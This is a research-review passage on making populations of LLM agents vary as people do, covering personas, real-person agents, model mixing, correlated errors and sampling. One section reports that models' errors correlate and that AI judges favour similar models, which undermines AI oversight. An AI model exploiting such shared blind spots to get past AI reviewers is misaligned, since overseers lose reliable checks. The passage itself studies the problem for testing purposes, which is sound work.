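Testers who want more variety from a single model can add detail to each persona, base it on a real person's answers, or plan the whole set so that its members differ. Each approach helps, but none has yet made agents vary as people do.

### How much detail does a persona need?

In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) tested the effect of persona detail on its own. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions that real users had put to a chatbot, such as why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women. The models answered without a persona and with 20 personas, each written at four lengths. The shortest gave only an occupation. The next added a name, age, race, gender and location, and the third also covered education, income, marriage, religion and politics. The longest included a life story of about 150 words.

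Yao collected the answers in three ways. For single answers, each agent replied once. For repeated questioning, Yao followed up twice by asking each agent what else it thought. In group discussions, five agents talked for three rounds and could read what the others had written.

A language model then split every response into separate opinions, and Yao turned each opinion into an embedding. The first kind of diversity is within a condition, meaning how far apart the opinions from one setup are:

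mean distance = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of opinions

Similarity is 1 for opinions with the same meaning and about 0 for unrelated ones. Yao also grouped similar opinions into types and counted the types in samples of equal size, so that agents would not seem more varied just because they said more.

The second kind is diversity between conditions, meaning how much one setup adds to another. If V is the effective number of distinct opinions, then for setups A and B:

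added variety = V(A and B together) − weighted average of V(A) and V(B)

Two setups can be equally diverse and still be worth combining. Suppose each produces the same number of statements, spread evenly over 20 distinct opinions. Combining them adds no new opinions if both produce the same 20, and 20 new ones if they have none in common.

The table shows the mean distance, averaged over the six models that completed every condition.

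| Persona | Single answers | Repeated questioning | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.603 | 0.655 | 0.642 |
| Occupation only | 0.667 | 0.726 | 0.709 |
| With basic demographics | 0.664 | 0.709 | 0.697 |
| With fuller demographics | 0.667 | 0.713 | 0.696 |
| With life story | 0.684 | 0.730 | 0.717 |

An occupation alone provided 78 to 94 percent of the gain from the longest personas. In single answers, adding basic demographics reduced the mean distance on three of the seven models, increased it on two and made no clear difference on the other two. Yao suggests that an occupation calls up a wide range of text, while demographic details push the model toward stereotypes. The wording may also have contributed, because in Yao's examples only the occupation prompt ends with "Respond from that perspective."

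Human judges compared pairs of responses without knowing which persona had produced them. They rated the response from the occupation-only persona broader in 38 percent of comparisons and the one from the persona with basic demographics broader in 29 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. They also tended to rate occupation-only responses broader than those from personas with life stories, by 44 to 27 percent, although the mean embedding distance was greater for life stories. Yao had told the judges not to count biographical detail as a new viewpoint, so the embedding distance may partly reflect that detail.

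Yao tried four simpler methods: asking for diverse perspectives, mentioning demographic categories, raising the temperature, and assigning personalities such as "analytical and cautious". Of these, assigning personalities worked best, but giving an occupation increased the mean distance about 2.5 times as much.

The benefit of personas also depends on how agents produce their answers. Compared with no persona, the longest personas increased the number of opinion types by 46 percent in single answers, 82 percent in repeated questioning and 15 percent in group discussion. Yao attributes the small gain in group discussion to agents converging as they read one another. But the discussions used only five personas, while the other two setups used 20, which may explain part of the gap. In a follow-up on one model, telling agents to look for disagreement raised the number of opinions per question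 from 72 to 120 but didn't increase the mean distance.

Repeated questioning and group discussion produced largely different opinions. On average, 79 percent of the opinion types from one method had no close match in the other, so Yao recommends combining the two. The same figure for two random halves of the single answers without personas was 29 percent. This baseline is probably too low, because those answers were less varied. Running the same discussion twice with the same five personas would give a fairer baseline.

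Yao also concludes that adding personas widens the range of opinions more than lengthening existing ones does. When Yao divided the 20 longest personas into groups of five, 59 to 82 percent of the opinion types in one group were missing from another. But the score for added variety averaged 8.4 between these groups, lower than the 9.3 between the basic-demographics and life-story versions of all 20 personas. Because the score grows with the number of opinions, small groups tend to score lower, so this comparison doesn't show which approach is better. Adding personas also doesn't fix homogeneity on its own, as the tests by Xiao and colleagues showed.

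### Agents built from real people

Agents that represent real people can predict those people's answers correctly and still vary too little as a population. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, guessing the most common answer to each question for everybody is right 59.3 percent of the time, but a population of agents that answered this way would have no variety.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) measured both accuracy and variety. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and the participants also took surveys and played economic games for real money. The first agents, which ran on GPT-4o and used the interview transcripts, matched participants' survey answers 85 percent as often as participants matched their own answers when asked again two weeks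 later.

Park and colleagues have since rebuilt the agents with Claude Opus 5.5. In the table, spread is the standard deviation of the answers relative to people's. Mismatch is the share of the group's answers that would have to change to match the participants' distribution, averaged over a slightly smaller set of questions.

| Source of answers | Same answer as the person | Spread | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
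| Agents given demographics | 60.4% | 0.70 | 24.4% |
| Agents given the interview | 69.4% | 0.84 | 12.5% |
| Agents given interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.87 | 10.6% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | – | 2.0% |

Richer information improved all three measures here, but accuracy and spread don't always rise together. Switching from GPT-4o to the more capable Opus made the agents about four percentage points more accurate, but it also made answers more uniform across the population. The GPT-4o agents had a spread of 0.93 with interviews and 0.94 with demographics alone, though some of their extra variety was random, because GPT-4o's answers changed more from one run to the next.

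The Opus agents' opinions were also too strongly correlated with one another. The average strength of the correlation between answers to two survey questions was 0.12 for people, 0.36 for agents given demographics and 0.21 for agents given interviews and surveys. Even among the agents given the most information, too few had unusual combinations of views.

In the economic games, richer information didn't help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for agents given demographics and 0.29 for agents given interviews and surveys, compared with 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everybody. Many safety tests measure choices like these, so personas that improve survey answers may do little to make agents' strategies more varied.

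The large study of digital twins mentioned earlier found smaller benefits even for survey answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave each twin its person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the two in 19 new studies. They defined accuracy as 1 minus the average error, measured as a share of the scale:

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people |
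|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The extra answers improved the correlation but barely changed the accuracy. To show how this can happen, Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar backgrounds who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Agents given only demographics might both answer 3. Twins given the full information might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order and the right distance apart, but each twin is still off by one point.

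The twins usually varied less than people did. Their answers were also closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. Park and colleagues found the opposite for the agents they gave the most information, whose answers matched the person's on 73 percent of questions and an uninformed model's on 64 percent.

The newer model may explain part of this difference, although Peng and colleagues saw little improvement when they tried other models, including Gemini 3 Pro. The questions probably matter too, because the 19 studies covered subjects such as hiring algorithms and luxury goods, often far from anything the twins had been told. Even after Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with others or with the interview, the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and enough to infer it for about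 four in ten. A tester who wants to know how people will react to an unfamiliar technology is asking a question more like those Peng and colleagues used.

The interviews didn't need to be very long. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 percent of each one, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. This fits Yao's finding that most of the benefit comes from the first details.

Even agents that start with real people's opinions can lose their variety. In *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents*, Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues (2026) built 514 agents, each based on a German who had answered a survey about ending approval of new combustion-engine cars. Each agent had 57 attributes and started with that person's level of support, on a scale from 1 to 6. In each of 16 rounds, the agents saw how support was distributed nationally and in their own state, then answered again.

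Many agents with moderate views moved to the strongest support. Most of them ended at 6 with one German prompt, but they spread between 4 and 6 with the equivalent English prompt. Average support was similar in both languages, so the average again hid the difference. Every agent saw the others' support in each round, so the experiment can't show how much of the shift came from social influence and how much from the model's own leanings.

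### Planning the whole population

A set of personas can include every human view at least once, or it can match how common each view is. Suppose 70 percent of people would obey a new rule, 25 percent would complain and 5 percent would evade it. A set of 30 personas with ten of each type covers all three responses but has far too many evaders. A set of 21 who obey and nine who complain is much closer to the real shares but has no evaders.

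In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) argue that stress tests should first cover the range of users, because rare users often cause the worst failures. They developed programs that write a set of personas for any situation, such as using food delivery apps in London. Each program receives two or three traits on which the personas should differ, assigns each persona a position on those traits, then writes the full descriptions.

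A system called AlphaEvolve improved these programs over 500 rounds, using a language model to rewrite the code and keeping the versions that scored best. The researchers scored each set of 25 personas by their answers to a questionnaire, using six measures:

- the share of possible answers that have a persona nearby
- the volume that the outermost personas enclose
- the smallest distance between two personas
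- the average distance between two personas
- the size of the largest gap
- how far the set departs from an even spread

On ten questionnaires not used in development, the best programs beat every alternative on all six measures. The alternatives included personas based on US demographic statistics and a program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for the same purpose. Paglieri and colleagues also report that their personas matched the distribution of real human traits better than sets designed to match it.

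These programs are told which traits the questionnaire will measure, so a high score partly shows that agents follow instructions. In a simulated town, the important trait may be one that nobody thought to list. If the personas differ in diet and budget but the crisis depends on how quickly people panic, the agents may all panic at the same moment.

A set that covers the range can still be adjusted to match the real shares. The weight for each type of persona is:

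weight = share among people / share among personas

In the example with ten personas of each type, the weights are 2.1 for those who obey, 0.75 for those who complain and 0.15 for those who evade the rule. These restore the shares of 70, 25 and 5 percent. Weighting cannot add evaders to a set that has none, which is a good reason to cover the range of behavior before weighting.

*Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) applies this idea to patterns of answers across a whole survey. It estimates how common each pattern is among people and among personas, ranks the personas by the ratio of the two, and keeps the top 70 percent. It then uses optimal transport to match personas to human respondents, giving every respondent equal weight and keeping the total distance between matched answers small. This aligns the personas with people on the survey used for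 matching, but it doesn't guarantee a match on other questions or in how the agents behave.

Very large collections make it easier to find unusual personas. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes 8.3 billion persona records, about one for every person alive, with up to 1,290 attributes each. A network of rules keeps the synthetic records plausible, for example by matching a persona's English skills to its first language and region. The researchers released about a million records, roughly 600,000 of them based on real biographies, product reviews and surveys. A tester could search the collection for personas with a particular disability or a low tolerance for risk.

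The size of the collection is a poor guide to the variety of behavior it produces, because every persona in a test still runs on an underlying model. In 400 trials, agents showed an assigned trait, or correctly held it back, 91.5 percent of the time. This measures whether agents follow their personas, and following them didn't ensure human variety in the tests by Xiao and colleagues. Li and colleagues themselves write that validation has to match the intended use.

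The ten depositors from the first section show why the intended use matters. A run on their bank can't start unless at least one of them is worried enough to withdraw first. A stress test must include such a depositor to reveal that the bank can fail. A forecast also requires knowing how common such depositors are. If one in 1,000 customers is that worried, only about 1 percent of random groups of ten will include one. A tester who put one in every group would discover the danger but greatly overestimate how often runs occur.

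For a forecast, the tester has to set each persona's share of the population before the simulation starts. Survey responses can be weighted afterward because the respondents don't affect one another. In the bank simulation, one withdrawal makes everyone else more worried, so giving the nervous depositor a lower weight afterward wouldn't undo the run.

An ordinary survey may be the best source for the share of people who give each answer. Park and colleagues compared their agents with the public results of the 2022 General Social Survey, which came from different people. The survey's shares differed from those of their participants by 7.1 percent, while the best agents' shares differed by 10.6 percent. The survey was much worse than the agents at predicting individuals, since guessing its most common answer was right only 56.3 percent of the time. Agents are more useful for questions that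 no survey has covered, but testers then have no human answers to check the agents' shares against.

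## Does mixing models from different developers restore variety?

Even a detailed persona leaves the underlying model unchanged. A tester can instead run some agents on other developers' models, which adds variance between models. How much this helps depends on how much the models differ.

### How similar are answers from different models?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models the same 100 open-ended requests, of the kind people send to chatbots, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were, with 1 as the highest possible score.

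When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, scored 0.81, and both began an advertisement for phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word, but they come from the same developer, so the match is weak evidence about mixing developers.

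Jiang and colleagues concluded that combining models may not produce true diversity. In their best-known example, they asked models for a metaphor involving time and described two clusters of answers, one about a river and one about a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, checked that description using answers from 43 of the original models. A river appeared in 90 percent of the answers and weaving in only 3 percent, with many rarer images making up the rest. So even with 43 models pooled, there was one dominant idea instead of two. Time was an extreme case, however, among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried on 15 newer models.

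### Similar compared with what?

Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are between 0.1 and 0.2, to show that their scores were high. Schaeffer and colleagues object that any two sensible answers to the same request will score above that baseline, because they share a topic and usually a vocabulary and format. A fairer baseline would be the similarity between two answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief.

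Schaeffer and colleagues found such pairs in two ways. For 15 requests, a language model sorted the answers by idea. For 50 requests, an algorithm clustered the answers' embeddings, and the researchers compared answers from different clusters.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by a language model) | 0.70 | 20% |
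| Same request, different ideas (sorted by clustering) | 0.72 | 32% |

Jiang and colleagues treated similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and reported that 61 percent of pairs exceeded that level even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Some sameness remains under this stricter baseline, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

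The remaining evidence about mixing is weak. The 61 percent figure describes answers from the same model, while the pairs with different ideas come from a pool of 43 models. The average scores between models, 0.71 to 0.82, are more relevant, but the low end of that range is about what two different ideas score.

Another of the original measurements suggests that models are far from interchangeable. For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and picked out the 50 that were most alike. These 50 came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinctive answer, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models.

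Neither study has human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Human answers matter here because people have likened time to a river since antiquity. If nine in ten people would also write about a river, a tester simulating people should want the same result from models.

### Similar meaning, different form

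Embeddings can also miss differences that readers notice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matches individual sentences. It did not correlate significantly with the ratings of form. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but people rated it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 for form.

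Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 279 requests using 25 measures. For each measure, they calculated the average distance between answers from the same model, between answers from different models, and between random answers to any of the requests. They combined these into a single score:

normalized similarity = (random distance − between-model distance) / (random distance − within-model distance)

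A score of 1 means that answers from different models are as close as answers from one model, so mixing models adds no variety. At 0, they are as far apart as random answers.

| Measure | Within a model | Between models | Random pairs | Normalized similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
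| Overlap in wording | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Opening phrases | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

The models tend to express similar content in different words and layouts, but the embedding score of 0.905 overstates their similarity. Answers from different models were 74 percent farther apart than answers from the same model. That difference looks small only because random pairs, which mostly answer unrelated requests, are so much farther apart. On sentence matching, answers from different models were 22 percent farther apart than answers from the same model.

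Qiu and colleagues also followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models moved apart on 14 of the 21 that did. Mixing models may therefore add more variety over using one model than it did in 2024. However, the largest increase was in how differently models end their answers, which rarely matters in a safety test. The two measures of meaning also gave opposite results, with the distance between models falling by 10 percent for whole-answer embeddings and rising by 9.6 percent for sentence matching. Since the models also changed in size and design, the cause of these trends is unclear.

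### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A panel of reviewers gains little from differences in wording if every member misses the same faults. When three reviewers each miss 10 percent of the faults in a program, 0.1 percent of the faults get past all three if their misses are independent, and 10 percent if they all miss the same ones.

Partial overlap is almost as damaging. If half of each reviewer's misses are faults that nobody on the panel can see, at least 5 percent of faults get through, 50 times the rate for independent reviewers. If only a tenth of the misses are shared, about 1.1 percent still get through.

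In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60 percent of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On a larger leaderboard with 349 models and more answer options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random.

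Choosing models from different companies reduced agreement on wrong answers only slightly. On the Stanford leaderboard, models from the same company agreed 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after Kim and colleagues accounted for accuracy. Accuracy mattered much more. They estimated that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13.5 points more often than two average models. A tester who picks the best model from each company may therefore get models whose remaining mistakes are often the same. Models from different companies also aren't necessarily independent. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong, they chose the same answer more than 99 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

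Random choice is a low baseline for agreement because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose models that err choose one wrong option 70 percent of the time and the other two 15 percent each. Two models with nothing else in common would then agree on 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 53.5 percent of their joint errors. Much of the 60 percent agreement could therefore come from tempting options, which might also mislead people.

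The format of a test can also create patterns in models' errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, which could result from shared gaps in knowledge. Apart from differences in overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which depended on one small model. Ali then rotated the options and counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right in every position. Only a marginal excess of shared patterns remained. This weakens the case for broad shared gaps in knowledge, but models can still choose the same wrong answers without them.

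A measure called error consistency corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two reviewers agree when both catch a fault or both miss it. If they are independent and each catches 90 percent of faults, they agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time. If half of their misses are shared, they agree about 90.5 percent of the time, and error consistency is 0.47. High agreement between accurate reviewers is therefore not a warning sign in itself.

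Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They counted different wrong answers as disagreement and used the probabilities that models assign to each option. They too found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Their baseline still treats all wrong options as equally likely, so tempting wrong options could account for part of the result.

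Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. The effect held for all nine judges after the researchers accounted for accuracy. A model from another company is therefore not necessarily an independent judge of the agents being tested.

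Correlated errors are harder to interpret in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Every forecaster faces the same outcomes, so errors correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters make independent random guesses that average 50 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. The reported correlations therefore don't show that the three models share a blind spot.

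In hiring, mixing models can greatly reduce the share of applicants whom every firm rejects, even when the models share errors. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If every firm used one model, they would all choose the same people, and 75 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When 20 firms used different models, around 20 percent got none. If the 20 firms had chosen independently at random, only 0.3 percent would have got none. Some of the applicants rejected by every firm in the mixed-model case may have been rejected for good reason, since some were a poor fit.

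In *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025), Gorecki and Hardt tested whether many models make the same decisions or whether equally accurate models disagree so much that outcomes become arbitrary. Their results also fell between the two. The 50 models they tested decided similarly, but changing the prompts produced some variety. A tester simulating many employers should therefore vary the instructions as well as the models.

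Adding variety can also worsen results if it means using weaker models. In Kim and colleagues' hiring market, firms did best with the latest model from each company, even though those models made more similar errors than randomly chosen ones. Mixing models also doesn't prevent agents from influencing one another, as Ganesh and colleagues found when failures persisted in their mixed panels.

### How models treat one another

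Models that share many mistakes can still fare very differently in a group. In Roytburg and Ippolito's simulated social networks, an agent's underlying model more strongly predicted the attention it received as the number of models grew. They used five open models of 20 to 32 billion parameters, each from a different developer: gpt-oss, Qwen3, GLM-4, Magistral and Gemma 4. Each simulation lasted 100 steps, and at each step about 30 percent of the agents read a feed of up to 20 posts and wrote a post or comment.

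The table shows how much of the variance in comments per post each factor explains on its own. In the last column, the factor is only whether the agent ran on gpt-oss or on any other model.

| Models in network | Agents | Simulations | Underlying model | Persona | gpt-oss or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 20 | 100 | 10.2% | 8.6% | 0.8% |
| Three | 30 | 90 | 15.6% | 7.0% | 9.3% |
| Four | 40 | 24 | 31.7% | 5.6% | 28.8% |

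The mix of models changed along with their number, so these results don't establish that every added model makes personas matter less. In the four-model networks, nearly all of the effect of an agent's model comes from gpt-oss. By design, gpt-oss was in 40 percent of the two-model networks, 60 percent of the three-model networks and all of the four-model networks. The 24 four-model simulations also always included Magistral, the least popular model, and never Gemma. Adding a different fourth model might have had a much smaller effect.

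However, the result doesn't come from fitting noise. When Roytburg and Ippolito used part of the data to predict the rest, the underlying model explained 7, 15 and 32 percent of the variance in networks of two, three and four models. The persona explained 7 percent in two-model networks and 3 percent in three-model networks. In four-model networks, predictions based on the persona were worse than guessing the average.

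In networks of two or three models, gpt-oss agents received 42 percent more comments than expected from their share of the population. The same persona drew 23 percent fewer comments per post when it ran on Magistral. gpt-oss attracted more comments partly because it wrote longer posts, and adjusting for length roughly halved its lead in the four-model networks. Once the researchers accounted for both length and wording, knowing which model wrote a post added almost nothing to predictions of the comments it received. Differences in length and wording that might look cosmetic when comparing single answers can therefore determine which agents get attention in a group.

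The platform's rules affected these differences too. The simulator normally stopped agents running any one model from posting much more than their share. Without this limit, GLM-4 agents wrote 74 to 83 percent of all posts, and in a three-model network they replaced gpt-oss agents as the group that received the most comments. In another test, Qwen agents stopped favoring gpt-oss when all agents saw the same ranking of posts instead of a partly random one.

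An agent's standing also depended on which other models were present. In a larger set of 63 four-model simulations, Magistral came last in 23 of the 24 without Gemma and in 30 of the 39 with Gemma.

### Variety among models or among people?

Testers need to see these differences when the deployed agents will run on several models. A one-model network wouldn't show that gpt-oss agents are popular and Magistral agents are ignored, just as a town of only Grok agents didn't show how much less crime they would commit alongside other models. The test also has to use the same mix of models as the deployment, because replacing a single model can change which agents the others ignore.

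A simulation of people is different, because a person's opinions don't depend on a choice between Qwen and Gemma. Roytburg and Ippolito took their personas from AI agents, so their networks can't show whether a mixture of models resembles a human community.

Mixing models can even make a poor simulation pass a check on its variance. Suppose people's answers to a question have a variance of 1.00. Half the agents run on a model whose answers average 2.2, and half on one whose answers average 3.8, with a variance of 0.36 within each half. The gap between the models adds 0.64, so the total variance is also 1.00. But moving an agent from one model to the other would shift its expected answer by 1.6 points, even if its biography stayed the same. A tester can detect this by rotating the models among the personas, as Roytburg and Ippolito did, and checking whether opinions follow the persona or the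 model.

A well-chosen mixture can still make a population behave more like people on a particular task. In Pham and colleagues' game about a race between AI companies, Claude Opus 5's games amounted to 1.8 effective types of player and Gemini-3-Flash's to 1.5. Pooling equal numbers of their games would give 2.3, close to the human 2.5. The pool would contain 34 percent cautious starters (39 percent among people), 56 percent aggressive starters (50 percent) and 10 percent catch-up players (6 percent). It would have no persisters, who make up 6 percent of people. The models also played only against copies of themselves, and might play differently against each other.

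Pooling Claude Sonnet 5 with GPT-5-nano would give only 1.3 types, because both usually start cautiously. A tester can't tell from the developers' names which pair will work better. The tester needs human results to choose the mixture, and more human results to check whether it also works on a different task.

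## Do changes to sampling or training restore variety?

A tester who wants to keep a single model can change how the software samples its answers, or train the model to give a wider range. Either can make answers more varied, sometimes by a lot. But most of these methods don't make the share of agents giving each answer match the share of people who give it, and few researchers have checked whether the added variety lasts once agents talk to one another.

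### Temperature acts on words

Raising the temperature is the cheapest method. In the earlier example of typicality bias, training cubed the probabilities of three equally good answers, which turned 60, 30 and 10 percent into 88.5, 11.1 and 0.4 percent. Since temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T, a temperature of 3 takes cube roots and so undoes the change:

0.885^(1/3) : 0.111^(1/3) : 0.004^(1/3) ≈ 0.96 : 0.48 : 0.16 = 60 : 30 : 10

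Raising the temperature would restore variety if the software chose among whole answers, but it chooses one token at a time and applies the temperature to each choice. Suppose an agent's answer about closing the main street starts with "yes" 99 percent of the time and "no" 1 percent of the time. At every later word, one suitable word has a probability of 99 percent, and 1,000 unsuitable words share the remaining 1 percent. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the share of "no" from 1 to 4.5 percent. It also raises the chance of an unsuitable word at each later step from 1 to 32 percent, because each of the 1,000 becomes more likely. The share of answers with no unsuitable words in the 20 words after the first falls from 82 percent to about one in 2,000.

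*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) recommends varying the temperature anyway and preventing nonsense by cutting off unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling, one such method, keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability, such as 95 percent. In the example, at temperature 1.5, a 95 percent cutoff removes "no" because "yes" alone has 95.5 percent. But it keeps most of the unsuitable words because the suitable word has only 68 percent. A cutoff low enough to remove all the unsuitable words would still remove "no".

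Raising the temperature added little variety in two studies. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), models gave ratings while playing people from different cultures. At a temperature of 2, most models wrote incoherent text. At 1.5, the open models' text was readable, but over 70 percent of their responses had an unusable format. Within the usable range, the ratings hardly changed, except that a Qwen model's effective number of answers rose by as much as 3.4 with one American persona. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) regenerated whole samples of simulated respondents with GPT, Gemini and Grok, and found nearly the same averages and standard deviations at temperatures of 0.2 and 1.

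Temperature had more effect in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), where raising it increased the variance of survey answers. Even at high temperatures, the small model Phi-3 with personas gave less varied answers than people did. Higher temperatures also made invalid answers much more common, especially from OpinionGPT, a model fine-tuned on text from different demographic groups.

A population's answers can have normal-looking variance even when part of the answer scale goes unused. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) gave open models a six-item questionnaire with five possible answers per item. Without a persona, the models chose the midpoint 60 percent of the time and one of the two ends otherwise, never the second or fourth option. The study therefore measured entropy, which is 0 bits when every answer is the same and 2.32 bits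 when all five are equally common. Entropy averaged 1.24 bits for the models and 2.20 for people. No temperature setting came close to closing the gap, but conditioning the agents on one other questionnaire raised their entropy to 2.01 bits.

On multiple-choice questions the answer can be a single token, so temperature does act on whole answers. But as *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) points out, raising it also moves the average toward the middle of the scale. Suppose a model answers on a scale of 1 to 5, with probabilities of 1, 2, 7, 30 and 60 percent. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 changes these to about 9, 11, 17, 28 and 35 percent. The standard deviation grows from 0.79 to 1.29, but the average drops from 4.46 to 3.69, so a tester who widens the spread this way distorts an average that may have been accurate.

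There is also no reason to expect any particular temperature to be correct. A 70 percent probability for "yes" may reflect the model's confidence about the typical answer rather than an estimate that 70 percent of people would say yes.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues designed verbalized sampling to get around the narrowing they attribute to typicality bias. A model asked for a joke about coffee keeps returning to its favorite one, but the most likely list of five jokes contains five different jokes. For a simulated person, the method works like this:

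1. The tester asks the model for several replies the person might give, each with a probability.
2. The software rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the five jokes' probabilities add up to only 0.62.
3. The software draws one reply according to these probabilities and adds only that reply to the conversation.

The table compares this with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a list without probabilities. The embedding scores run from 0 to 100, and the human ratings from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

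| Measure and task | One answer | List | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Embeddings, stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Embeddings, jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Human ratings, poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Human ratings, stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Human ratings, jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list alone accounts for 59 to 89 percent of the improvement, as measured by embedding scores. Human raters' judgments agreed with those scores for jokes but showed almost no benefit from a plain list for stories, so the probabilities may help more with longer texts. The human study was small, with 90 pairs of texts per task.

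*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities added little variety and sometimes reduced it. The researchers requested up to 50 answers to simple questions and measured what share of the possible answers the model covered. GPT-4o covered 89.8 percent when they just asked for all the answers, 84.3 percent when they also asked for probabilities, and 68.6 percent with Zhang and colleagues' original prompt. A small Llama model covered 88.6, 89.8 and 79.2 percent, respectively.

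Lists and basic verbalized sampling both lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Quality fell further when Zhang and colleagues asked for too many candidates at once. Variants that had the model reason first, or that requested candidates over several turns, avoided the drop. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, which is encouraging for testers who use leading models.

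The probabilities that models state may not match how often people give each answer. When asked to name a US state, one model gave California a probability of 25 percent and Alaska 17 percent, but that doesn't mean one person in six would say Alaska. Zhang and colleagues compared stated probabilities with an estimate of what models learn in pretraining, rather than with people's answers. More encouragingly, Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models are fairly good at stating group percentages, but they asked about whole groups rather than one person's possible replies.

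The best comparison with people uses conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to give part of a $2 payment to charity. Zhang and colleagues had models play the potential donors, using the personas of real participants, and compared their donations with those in 200 human conversations. Verbalized sampling brought the distribution of donations closer to the human one for every model shown. With it, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small Llama model fine-tuned on 739 of the human conversations, and DeepSeek-R1 came closer than the fine-tuned model to the median human donation. One of the two best versions of the method ignored the probabilities the model gave and picked one of its candidate responses at random, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from having alternatives to choose from.

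Drawing replies at random can also create the wrong kind of variety by making each agent inconsistent over time. A resident who opposes closing the main street will probably still oppose it the next day. If the software draws a new opinion each day, the town's overall split may look right while individual residents keep changing sides. The tester can avoid this by drawing an opinion once, storing it in the agent's memory, and redrawing only on matters where a person would waver.

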